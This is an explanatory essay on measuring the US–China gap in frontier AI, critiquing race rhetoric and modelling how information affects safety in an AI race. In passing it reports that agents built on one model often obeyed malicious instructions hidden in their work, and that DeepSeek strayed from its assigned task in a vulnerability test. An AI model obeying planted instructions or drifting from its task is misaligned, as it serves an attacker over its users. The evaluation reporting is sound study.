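| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| UK AI Security Institute | Cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
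| Center for a New American Security, 2026 | Chinese and American models | 3 to 12 months |
| Stanford, March 2026 | Best models on Arena | 2.7 percent |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, October 2026 | Best models on LiveBench | 3 percent |
| Artificial Analysis, November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 | 47 points against 65 |

Epoch's four-month estimate is closer to CAISI's eight-month one than it looks. The open-weight models were 8 index points behind on average, and the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points is about seven months of progress. Epoch also compares the gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released roughly eight months apart. The four-month estimate would be consistent with this if closed models improved unusually fast in early 2026, since open models could then be 8 points behind after only four months.

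The four-month figure also describes the open-weight gap, which differs from the gap between countries. The leading open-weight models are mostly Chinese, but a Chinese company can keep its best model closed, as Alibaba did with Qwen 4, and an American company can publish its weights. A government worried about hackers should care about the open-weight gap, because users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models. The comparison between countries is better for judging what China's best laboratories can do.

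The percentages are much less useful. If the top Arena ratings were around 1,500, a lead of 2.7 percent was about 40 points, and the leading American model would win roughly 56 percent of its contests against the best Chinese one. That lead is narrow, but it reflects which answers people prefer in a chat. Voters can easily judge tone and clarity, but few would notice which model could break into a network. A percentage of an Arena rating also has no clear meaning, because the scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would cut the gap to about 1.6 percent without changing any model's chance of winning.

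On LiveBench, the best American model scored 83.4 out of 100 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1. DeepSeek's score was 2.8 percent lower, but it missed 14 percent more points than the American model (18.9 versus 16.6). The Business Times reported that only three of the top 15 models were Chinese.

The measured gap can also change when the test changes. When GLM-5.3 came out in the summer of 2026, it scored 60 on the Artificial Analysis index, 3 points behind Anthropic's Opus 5, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. By late November the leading Chinese model was 18 points behind. Some of the increase came from new American models, but Tom's Hardware notes that Artificial Analysis had also changed its method and that Chinese models did slightly worse on the added tests, including one that measures how often a model makes things up.

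Supporters of either government can cite an estimate that suits them. Four days after the Bloomberg Intelligence estimate, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a gap of around 3 percent, the lowest on record.

### Do private tests always show a wider gap?

*GLM-5.3*, an article in Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, explains why scores on well-known benchmarks tend to overstate a model's ability. Many developers buy training data for the benchmarks they are behind on. Chinese companies have a strong reason to do this, because high scores help them raise money and lift the share price of those that are listed. But Interconnects calls the practice standard across the industry, so it would explain the gap between public and private results only if Chinese developers did more of it than American ones.

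Z.ai said that GLM-5.2, which it released in June 2026, was between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in ability, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

A November test produced the opposite result. The Israeli firm A Security built web applications that no model could have seen in training, put flaws in them, and asked seven models to find the flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 percent of the flaws in every run, and GLM-5.3 found 86 percent, at least as many as any of the five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. DeepSeek cost $0.81 per confirmed flaw, compared with $9.54 to $31.85 for the American models.

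This result does not establish that China leads in hacking. A Security tested the models inside its own system, left some costs out of its totals and included no Anthropic models. DeepSeek also strayed from its assigned task more often than the others. The test involved finding planted flaws in a small web application, which is easier than attacking a modern browser, a task on which Chinese models do much worse. Still, the result shows that private tests do not always favour American models.

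Some people think the gap is smaller than any benchmark shows because China has more engineers, electricity and data, but evidence in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* (December 2026) suggests that these supposed advantages will not close it quickly. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it is still short of advanced chips. Chinese text makes up only about 1.1 percent of the web, so laboratories in both countries train on much the same material. These advantages could matter more if China solved its chip shortage.

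### Chinese models before and after V4 Pro

CAISI's first evaluation of Chinese models, in September 2025, covered DeepSeek's R1, an updated R1 and V3.1. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model solved over 20 percent more software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model, and that an American model of similar ability cost 35 percent less on average. By May 2026 the cost advantage had mostly passed to DeepSeek.

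CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, was only modestly better than DeepSeek's V3.1. It solved 56 percent of the problems in SWE-Bench Verified, compared with 55 percent for V3.1 and 25 percent for the original R1. Six months later, V4 Pro solved 74 percent, a much larger improvement.

CAISI's July assessment found GLM-5.2 level overall with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and level in cyber skills with Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. GLM-5.2 came out in June, so the gap was about six months overall and four in cyber. The four-month cyber gap gives some support to the two House chairmen who warned in November that Chinese models might no longer trail by a safe six months in areas like cyber.

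GLM-5.2's two-month gain on V4 Pro in the overall figure may come as much from a change in the mix of tests as from better models. On the seven science, mathematics and software benchmarks that CAISI gave both models, their scores were never more than about two points apart, and V4 Pro was ahead on PortBench. GLM-5.2 was better at the hacking puzzles, but the July assessment had no benchmark for abstract reasoning, where V4 Pro had lost the most ground to Opus 4.6.

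Moonshot's Kimi K3 arrived on 16 July and produced the sharpest disagreement. It came within reach of the leaders on the Artificial Analysis index, beating Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, responded with a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". He wrote that Kimi K3 had overturned the usual view of a six-to-eight-month gap, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

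A week after the release, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reached a very different conclusion about its hacking skills. In one test, ExploitBench, a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. The hardest goal is to make the target run any code the attacker chooses. Kimi K3 did not achieve this for any of the flaws, while the best American models did so for an average of 20.

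In the other test, the models attacked a simulated company network that had no defenders. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, so it could probably break into a small, badly defended network if someone gave it a way in.

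The assessment was quick and narrow, and its overall cyber rating for Kimi K3 relied on ExploitBench alone. Scores on that benchmark also vary with the set-up. The joint team scored GLM-5.2 at 24 percent, two weeks after CAISI had scored it at 21 percent. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the weak results. A distilled model might do well on common tasks and poorly on rare, difficult ones.

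Fedasiuk and the two institutes could all be right, since Kimi K3 may have nearly caught up in everyday coding and office work while remaining far behind in attacking software. The Artificial Analysis score is much more relevant to an employer choosing a model than to a defence official.

CAISI appears to have published no evaluation of a Chinese model since Kimi K3, so its evaluations don't cover GLM-5.3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash or Kimi K3.1 Pro. Tom's Hardware reports an Epoch estimate that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind Anthropic's Opus 5.5. It says the gap may be growing towards nine months, because Chinese developers have reportedly lost access to rented chips and Anthropic has strengthened its defences against distillation. The nine-month figure is a guess about the effect of these changes, not a measurement.

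The Center for a New American Security wants the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of every major Chinese model release, according to Huxiu's translation. CAISI took a week to partially test Kimi K3 and three weeks to test GLM-5.2 more fully. Three days would be enough to warn companies about an obvious danger, but an estimate of the US–China gap in months made that quickly would probably be wrong.

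### Can the Commerce Department measure its own side fairly?

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American companies, and most of its findings favour them. When NIST announced CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". His remarks went well beyond what the benchmarks could show.

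After the V4 Pro report, a commenter in the online discussion *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind* said that American models did best on tests that only the American government could run. The commenter worried that an evaluator could unintentionally bias the result by overlooking faults in its set-up for some models but not others. The commenter would not have been surprised if Chinese evaluators had reached the opposite conclusion.

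The complaint is fair for PortBench, because outsiders cannot check it. It has less force for ARC-AGI-2, which belongs to a private foundation, and CTF-Archive, which is public, and V4 Pro did badly on both. Set-up errors remain possible, but CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two benchmarks before reporting on GLM-5.2. It also used Z.ai's recommended prompt for the mathematics tests. The model scored 5 to 10 percent lower without that prompt, so an evaluator who wanted the model to look bad could have left it out.

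CAISI has also published results favourable to Chinese developers, including DeepSeek's lower costs and the judgement that a Chinese company probably had the world's best open-weight model. In September 2025 CAISI found that AI agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as agents using American models to obey malicious instructions hidden in their work. Ten months later it reported that none of the publicly known attacks of this kind had succeeded against GLM-5.2, another Chinese model.

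The department also has conflicting interests in how large the gap appears. Evidence of a large American lead helps sell American AI abroad and makes approving chip exports look harmless, while evidence of a small lead would help CAISI argue for a bigger budget.

Bias is easier to see in what CAISI chooses to measure. One of its tests counts how often a model repeats misleading claims by the Chinese Communist Party. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 percent of the party's talking points in Chinese and 7 percent in English. That is useful to know, but the test includes only the party's claims, so it cannot show whether an American model repeats misleading claims by the US government.

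How testers handle safeguards also affects which country appears to lead. In the July assessments, CAISI tested American models with some of their safety filters switched off, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. This is the right way to compare national capabilities. But a customer choosing between the public versions would find the American models less helpful for hacking than their scores suggest, and the Chinese ones about as helpful.

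A consistent difference between CAISI's results and those of outsiders who tested the same models would be stronger evidence of bias, but there is little sign of one so far. CAISI's estimate of an eight-month gap for V4 Pro is close to Epoch's seven-month average, and the gap it reported in July was smaller, which favours China. It would also be suspicious if CAISI published quickly when Chinese models did badly and stayed silent when they did well. Its silence since July has coincided with claims of near parity, though a shortage of staff or money could explain it equally well.

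CAISI could remove much of the doubt by following its own advice. In February 2026, according to the AI research group Future Ethics, CAISI researchers and colleagues at NIST published guidance saying that evaluators should state which statistical model they use, disclose its assumptions and sometimes report results from several models. CAISI states its model and assumptions, but it has not shown how its eight-month estimate would change if it dropped a domain, weighted the benchmarks differently or left out its private tests. A range such as "five to nine months, depending on the tests" would be harder to quote but would reflect the uncertainty more honestly.

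Outside checking would also help. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 gave the British government a chance to object, but Britain is an American ally and its institute would convince few people in Beijing. CAISI could publish a result for every task on its public benchmarks and let the Government Accountability Office inspect the private ones. It could also send each developer, Chinese or American, the results for its models a few days before publication and print any reply.

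## Does the race argument push the United States and China into an arms race?

An estimate that China is eight months behind in AI could persuade Congress either that the United States has time to be careful or that it needs to hurry. Critics of the race argument expect Congress to hurry. They think American politicians and companies make a race with China more likely by repeatedly describing one, and some critics doubt that China was racing in the first place.

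### Arms races and ordinary competition

In an arms race, two or more states build up their military power mainly in response to each other. Each treats a rival's gain as its own loss, because the rival might one day use its weapons against it. Companies competing for customers have less to fear. If AMD makes a better chip than Nvidia, Nvidia loses sales, but nobody is in danger and customers are better off.

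People use the word "race" for both arms races and other kinds of competition. In *AGI*, slides for a talk, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019) listed competition for researchers, for business uses of AI and for emerging markets alongside national strategies and military applications, and noted that competition can drive innovation. A country can compete in most of these areas without entering an arms race.

Writers in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, object that AI competition is not a race because it has no finish line. Knowledge about AI also spreads quickly, because developers copy each other's work and train their models on the outputs of other developers' models, so the leader cannot keep its lead. Those who expect AI to speed up its own development would reply that there is a finish line, and that the first country to cross it could stop the others.

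The belief that the winner takes everything could be dangerous even if it is wrong. According to a commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, nobody in a normal market would build a product with a 50 percent chance of exploding. A government might still launch an AI system that it knew to be unsafe if it feared a rival's system more. This reasoning requires both governments to hold the winner-takes-everything belief, which is much easier to find in Washington than in Beijing.

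### How the security dilemma works

Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, gave the best-known account of the security dilemma in 1978. The dilemma arises because states can see each other's weapons but not each other's intentions. Jervis thought its severity depended on whether attacking was easier than defending, and on whether outsiders could tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. A neighbour can ignore a fortress because it cannot be used to invade, but tanks can be used either to defend a border or to cross it. The dilemma is worst when attackers have the advantage and all preparations look alike, because even a cautious state then has a reason to arm early.

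A satellite photograph of a building full of Nvidia H100s would not show whether the chips were processing hospital records or choosing military targets. A model that finds flaws in a bank's software can help the bank fix them or help a thief exploit them. Quantum technology is a little easier to interpret, because replacing encryption is purely defensive, whereas a code-breaking machine threatens everyone still using the old encryption.

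Experts disagree about whether AI favours the attacker. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reviews fears that AI could defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent or help states invent biological weapons. It also cites the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could defeat such efforts even if a superintelligence led them. Other writers expect spies to steal any advantage before it matters. Rendall and colleagues reply that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make governments quick to shoot in a crisis.

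The paper points out that AI is harder to count than aircraft or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise, so two governments could both expect to win the same war. It is more cautious about predicting deliberate attacks on a rival's AI industry, because both countries have nuclear weapons, superintelligence is still a theory, and many officials regard it as science fiction. The danger would rise if one side's AI were plainly improving itself, or if an AI race worsened a crisis over Taiwan and its chip factories.

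The usual remedy for an arms race is a treaty that limits particular weapons, but such treaties work badly for a technology that both hospitals and armies use. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) expresses similar doubt about traditional arms control and suggests new arrangements, such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian applications. Its contributors disagree about whether the main danger is the race itself or the uncertain period before anyone has built AGI.

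### The criticism, step by step

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh separated the dangers of talking about a race from the dangers of running one. Talk alone can do harm by making careful discussion look like delay. A real race would also reward developers for cutting corners on safety and make conflict more likely, and its winner might end up with too much power. They acknowledged that the talk had some basis, since companies were competing for a small number of talented researchers and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI.

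Their warning soon spread to other work on AI ethics. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a review of ethical guidelines, repeats their concern that a race makes technical precautions, cooperation and dialogue less likely, whether the race is real or only a story. It adds that in practice an AI race had "long since established itself". Put together with later work, the argument runs like this:

1. American politicians and companies describe AI as a race that China might win.
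2. Anyone who proposes safety tests or regulation then seems to be helping China.
3. Developers release models sooner and check them less.
4. Chinese officials conclude that Washington wants to dominate them, and they speed up their own work.
5. Washington treats the Chinese response as proof that the race was real all along.

The evidence is strongest for the first two claims, because speeches and lobbying happen in public. It is hard to show that fear of China makes developers careless, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also racing each other and would probably hurry even if China had no AI industry.

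The evidence about Chinese officials is mostly testimony. Samm Sacks, of the American think tank New America, was in Shanghai in July 2025 when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant at a meeting there said the plan made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures. The story is plausible and alarming, but one remark does not show that Beijing changed a policy.

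Sacks gives this account in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, whose author also co-wrote a 2026 paper with Ó hÉigeartaigh on the technology industry's use of the China argument. The article discloses a possible bias, since Transformer's main funder is the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, which the article includes among the groups that shaped the Biden administration's thinking about China.

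Ó hÉigeartaigh has become blunter since 2018. Transformer quotes him as calling a race towards decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction", partly because it could come true if enough people believed it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage that makes the same case. A race needs at least two competitors trying to win, but the stronger versions of the story come almost entirely from the West, often from people who would profit from it. On this view, the real race to AGI is between companies mostly based in the United States. Ó hÉigeartaigh makes the same claim in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*.

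Other critics accept the advocates' assumptions. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about survival. They argue that a rival that saw the United States getting close to superintelligence would then have a strong reason to attack first. The race would also raise the risk of losing control of the technology and would weaken democracy at home. Advocates can reject this argument by doubting that the advantage would be decisive, but they would then lose their best reason for racing.

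### Is China running the same race?

In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Ó hÉigeartaigh's own slides quote its aim "to build China's first-mover advantage", so the language of racing is not purely Western. But the plan's economic target was a core AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan by 2030, about $150 billion at the time. That would be a large industry, but the target is very modest for a government that expected AI to transform the world economy.

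Later documents focus more on using AI than on building the most powerful version of it. The State Council's AI+ plan, published in August 2025, calls for AI agents and similar applications to reach more than 70 percent of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. As Transformer notes, the plan does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The National Development and Reform Commission, which does much of China's economic planning, has compared AI with the steam engine and electricity. That comparison is close to Jeffrey Ding's view of what makes countries powerful.

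China's new five-year plan, from March 2026, states that the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". This wording commits the government to very little, but it puts AGI on the official agenda. The Chinese term is less dramatic than the English one because it can simply mean AI with many uses.

Chinese spending supports the same conclusion. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, had raised about $2 billion from investors and its share listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. In January 2025 the state-owned Bank of China promised 1 trillion yuan, about $137 billion at the time, for AI companies and their suppliers over five years. That comes to about $27 billion a year, while American companies are spending hundreds of billions on data centres.

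Several Chinese executives want to build AGI, including the heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba, but some leading Chinese scientists doubt that larger language models will lead to it. Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed institute for general AI in Beijing, thinks a truly general AI would need a body and experience of the physical world.

Public plans are weak evidence about secret ones, because a government that wanted a surprise lead would be unlikely to announce it. But a secret project on the American scale would need an enormous number of advanced chips, which China is short of. Transformer reports that Beijing has made no concerted effort to centralise control of the country's computing power. If the government took tens of thousands of chips from Alibaba or Tencent, their customers and foreign suppliers would probably notice. Rendall and colleagues concluded in October 2026 that China did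 not "yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", though that could change.

The contest is not entirely a fiction, because the United States and China are in something like an arms race over drones and targeting. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) describes Chinese work on autonomous vehicles and weapons, data processing, decision-making and "cognitive warfare", which means influencing what an enemy thinks. China's armed forces have planned for what they call "intelligentised" warfare since at least 2019, and their requests for Nvidia chips fit that plan. The United States is doing much the same in military AI, even if it is the only one of the two with companies spending hundreds of billions of dollars in pursuit of AGI.

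### How China already monitors the United States

China was monitoring foreign technology long before American senators proposed that the United States do the same. In 1956 its government founded what is now the Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China, which collects foreign research and analyses it for officials. Ministries, provinces and the armed forces have similar institutes. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, described this network in 2021. Much of the work uses journals, patents and conference papers that anyone can read, and it has traditionally aimed to help Chinese laboratories and factories catch up.

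The institute and Peking University also published an AI innovation index in 2022 that ranked the United States first and China second. China therefore already has an official body that does part of what the senators wanted, and its officials could hardly call an American equivalent a provocation.

Still, the Chinese example does not prove that monitoring is harmless. The network found foreign work worth learning from, which probably helped China narrow the gap that now worries Washington. An American office, by contrast, would study a country that is behind in most of the technologies the office cared about, so its reports might be less useful to engineers and more useful to politicians looking for a threat.

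### The commission that asked for a Manhattan Project

The critics' strongest evidence comes from one of the monitoring bodies. In November 2024 the USCC's top recommendation was that Congress set up and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It also wanted the government to have the power to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon to give the AI industry its highest priority rating, which obliges suppliers to fill orders with that rating before any others. All twelve commissioners, from both parties, voted for the report.

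The commissioners argued that whichever country led in key technologies, especially those with first-mover advantages, would tip the balance of power and profit from its lead far into the century. Two of them explained the proposal to Axios (2025). Michael Kuiken, who had suggested it to his colleagues, told them to assume that China could surprise the United States at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to discover that China was ahead. Randall Schriver was more worried about complacency than about a lack of regulation.

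Kuiken's advice is odd for a member of a body that Congress created to monitor China. If officials should act as though China may already be ahead, no finding about China's actual position could change the policy. Intelligence agencies have missed important developments before, and a planner who waited for proof might wait too long. But if the government races whatever the evidence shows, it will sometimes race when it has no rival.

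The report offered little evidence on this point. In its summary of findings on AI, the commission reported that the United States led in total computing power and in AI models, and that China was advancing quickly with "mixed success". It did not report a Chinese AGI programme. Its definition of AGI was also inconsistent. It described systems "as good as or better than" people in every kind of thinking, then added that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system that only matched people would meet just the first part of that definition.

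Axios asked Kuiken about the danger that people could lose control of AGI. He accepted that there were risks but said he would rather the American government had the technology than the Chinese one. Most Americans would share that preference, but it does not address the danger that neither government would be in control. That danger was one reason Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rejected the proposal.

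The comparison with the original Manhattan Project is less encouraging than the commissioners may have intended. American scientists began work on the bomb because they feared Germany would build one first. Germany had given up on a crash programme in 1942, but the Americans carried on even after Allied investigators learned in late 1944 how little it had achieved. The project produced a working bomb, but the Soviet Union tested its own just over four years after the first American test, partly thanks to spies.

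Congress has not created the AGI programme. When Axios spoke to the commissioners in February 2025, they were still promoting the idea to members of Congress, who were busy with the budget. When President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025, he borrowed the commission's comparison with the Manhattan Project to describe the mission's urgency, but its purpose is to apply AI to scientific research using the Energy Department's data and computers. By June 2026 Representative Pat Harrigan was proposing only that the Pentagon study whether to build AGI in secret. American companies had already gone ahead with their own money, so the commission's proposal probably did little to speed up AI development.

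The commission gave the idea of a race the authority of an official body. In ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report*, the commissioner Leland Miller says that staff often push back when commissioners want to say something the evidence does not support. This seems to work better for the research than for the recommendations. The commissioners are political appointees with a legal duty to propose laws, so they will tend to look for something to recommend. Kuiken credits the commission with ideas that later reached Congress, including restrictions on Chinese biotechnology companies.

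### "China will win" as an argument about AI rules

American companies have cited competition with China to resist regulation since at least 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that limits on technologies such as facial recognition could leave the United States behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that a California bill requiring safety tests for powerful models would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed the bill, though he gave other reasons.

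The argument became more common in 2025. When DeepSeek released its R1 model on the day of Trump's inauguration, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said it showed Trump was right to cancel Biden's executive order on AI. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on the AI Action Plan and cited the rivalry in support of each of its requests, including looser copyright rules for training data. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), this rhetoric has led the United States to sacrifice domestic regulation. At a Senate hearing in May, Ted Cruz, a Republican, said America had to beat China in the AI race, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, said "we want to win against China".

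Cruz and Cantwell wanted different things, however. Cantwell sponsors the bill that would give CAISI a basis in law, so for her the rivalry is a reason to test models and set standards. Cruz supported a long ban on state AI laws, which lobbyists promoted with advertisements about China gaining an advantage. Invoking China helps a proposal in Washington, but the Senate still removed the ban from a budget bill in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

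Supporters of chip controls also cite China, but to argue the opposite. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has long warned that China could overtake the United States if it built powerful AI first, and he wants tighter chip controls. Nvidia says that America wins by selling its technology to the world. Both companies use competition with China to argue for policies that suit their business, which is a good reason not to rely on either to measure the gap between the two countries.

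By 2026 the argument had moved on to whether the industry should slow down. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists to call for international cooperation on AI, conservatives accused him of associating with Chinese officials. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting another country set the global standard. In August Zuckerberg said it was important to speed up American innovation and slow down geopolitical rivals. In September Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" after Amodei had called on developers to pace their progress.

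People who want to slow AI development can also cite the rivalry. A longer lead gives American developers more time to test their models before a rival catches up, so limits on chip sales are compatible with a slower pace at home. The same eight-month gap could justify a few months of extra testing. This argument depends on an accurate estimate of the lead, because developers cannot safely use the time for testing without knowing how much they have.

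### The case for measuring anyway

Supporters of a monitoring body have a strong reply to this criticism. China's drive to make its own chips began years before the American controls, and its AI plan dates from 2017. Transformer itself traces American fears of losing an AI race to that plan, so those fears were partly a response to a Chinese decision. China's armed forces would be buying drones and computers even if American senators did not call the contest a race.

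Outsiders can also measure Chinese progress, at least in part. CAISI can download DeepSeek's models and test them, and TechInsights can cut open a Huawei phone. Such tests might show that China is a few months behind in some tasks and years behind in others. Refusing to run them would not make Chinese models any weaker, and Congress would have to rely on the claims of the most outspoken people.

According to a New Yorker story cited by Transformer, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI sold services to the Pentagon, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. A competent monitoring body could have checked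 both claims about China within weeks.

Critics of the race argument could benefit most from the office's work. Their central claim is that China is mostly not racing to AGI. Testing it requires evidence about Chinese budgets, chip purchases and government orders, which an office with access to intelligence could examine far better than academics can. Transformer says American debate lacks a rigorous, evidence-based understanding of Chinese policy. If that is the problem, studying China less would not solve it.

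The critics could answer that the office would study what worries its customers. It would measure chips, models and logical qubits, which are easy to present as a score, and spend less time on what Chinese leaders want to do with them. A report that China had caught up on a coding test would be more likely to make headlines than one that Beijing was mainly trying to put AI into factories. The bill proposing the office does not require it to assess rivals' aims, and adding that duty would cost little.

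### Does monitoring itself escalate?

Critics tend to group several American policies together under the race argument, but some of them affect China much more directly than others.

| American action | How Beijing might read it | Evidence of a Chinese response |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | An attempt to hold back its economy and armed forces | Strong |
| Subsidies for chip factories | A challenge to its own industry | Weak, since China's chip fund came eight years before the CHIPS Act |
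| Speeches and strategies about winning | A declaration that Washington wants dominance | Some testimony, little on actual decisions |
| Monitoring | A hostile act, or preparation for new controls | No clear case |

Export controls provide the clearest example of action and reaction. On 29 September 2025 BIS issued its Affiliates Rule on companies owned by restricted firms. Ten days later China announced much wider limits on exports of rare earths, the metals that go into magnets, motors and many weapons. In November the two governments suspended both measures under a truce. Kuiken himself told ChinaTalk to expect "a cycle of measures and countermeasures", which fairly describes a security dilemma in trade.

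No similar escalation has followed a report measuring China's capabilities. The USCC has published annual reports for more than two decades, and Chinese foreign ministry spokesmen regularly dismiss them as biased. CAISI has published several evaluations of Chinese models, some of them unflattering, without any visible change in Chinese policy. The critics cite speeches, lobbying campaigns, chip limits and government programmes, and seldom, if ever, trace an escalation to such a report.

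This evidence is limited because few people have studied the question. Chinese officials do not explain publicly why they fund a laboratory, and the United States has never had a body as prominent as the one the senators proposed. An annual official ranking might alarm Washington more than a staff paper does if it showed the United States losing, or alarm Beijing if it showed the United States winning.

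Monitoring could also escalate the contest indirectly, by giving the government arguments for harsher measures. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence warned in 2021 that China's plans and progress should concern all Americans. It called for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment and a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending. Its report both assessed China and recommended policies, as the USCC's did three years later. At least one person who had worked at the commission later helped design the October 2022 export controls.

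But BIS issued those controls, the largest single step in the contest so far, when no federal office regularly compared American and Chinese AI. The lack of a monitoring body did not prevent escalation. A good one might have led to narrower or wider controls, depending on what it found and whether its staff also recommended policy. The sponsors of the 2023 bill wanted their office to recommend policy too. Congress could reduce the risk of an arms race by giving that job to others, so that the office that finds a gap does not also propose the programme to close it.

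## Does better information about a rival make a race safer?

Even a monitoring body that left policy to others could make a race more dangerous, because competitors may take more risks once they learn how close they are. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built the best-known formal model of an AI race and found, to their surprise, that the danger grows as competitors learn more about one another. Ten years later, other researchers changed one of the model's assumptions and found that information made the race safer in many cases.

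### A race between two teams

In the model, several teams, which could be companies or countries, race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability $c$ between 0 and a maximum $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety $s$ from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is $c-s$, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winning team's AI works as intended with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

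Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at $1-e$, where $e$ is enmity. At $e=0$ a team does not mind who wins, and at $e=1$ it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The teams reach a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own level of safety.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by $\Delta$. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the laggard can overtake only by going below $s-\Delta$, so its chance of a successful AI would be at most $s-\Delta$. If it lets the leader win, it can expect $(1-e)s$. It has no reason to overtake as long as

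$$s-\Delta \le (1-e)s, \qquad \text{which means} \qquad s \le \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses a safety level of $\Delta/e$, or 1 if the gap $\Delta$ is larger than the enmity $e$.

With enmity at 0.5 and a gap of 0.4, the leader's safety is 0.8, so the chance of disaster is 20 percent. The laggard could still win by cutting its own safety to just below 0.4, but its chance of success would then also be below 0.4. It does better by letting the leader win, which is worth half of 0.8, or 0.4. With a gap of 0.1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent.

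If a monitoring body correctly reported that the gap had narrowed from 0.4 to 0.1, the risk would quadruple, because the leader would cut its precautions knowing that a slightly more reckless rival could now beat it. A report that the gap had widened from 0.1 to 0.4 would have the opposite effect. At a gap of 0.5, the leader could take every precaution and still win.

Whether publishing capabilities is dangerous on the whole therefore depends on how often the competitors turn out to be close. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these risks of disaster for two teams:

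| Enmity | Maximum capability ($\mu$) | Teams know nothing | Each knows only its own capability | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is safest because a team that doesn't know whether it is strong or weak gains little from a gamble. In 2013 the researchers thought AI development was close to this state, since nobody knew how hard the problem was. Governments and companies now have a much better idea of their own abilities, so a monitoring body would move them from the fourth column to the fifth. That raises the risk in two of the four rows, lowers it in one and leaves it unchanged in the other. The paper's summary, that more knowledge means more danger, is stronger than its formulas support.

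The two columns differ because teams cut corners for different reasons. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners when it is weak, so the winner is likely to have cut corners only when every team is weak. When everyone's capability is public, the leader cuts corners whenever the runner-up is close, even if both are strong. Close finishes become more common as the number of teams grows. With five teams instead of two, the 42 percent in the first row rises to 67 percent. This matters because several leading US AI companies are racing one another as well as China.

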